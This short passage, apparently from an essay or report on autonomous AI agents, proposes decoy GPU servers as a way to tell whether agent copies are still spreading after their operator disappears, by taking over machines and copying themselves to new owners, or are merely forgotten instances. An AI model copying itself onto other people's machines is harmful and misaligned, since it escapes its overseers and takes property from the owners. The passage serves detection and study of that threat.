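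Decoy servers with graphics processors could provide the evidence. Suppose an operator disappears in March, and in September a decoy receives a copy of the agent from a machine that another copy took over in August. If investigators also find copies on machines belonging to nine other owners, the population meets the test. If they find copies only on the ten servers that were already running them in March, these are forgotten agents, which will disappear as the servers' owners stop paying or notice them.
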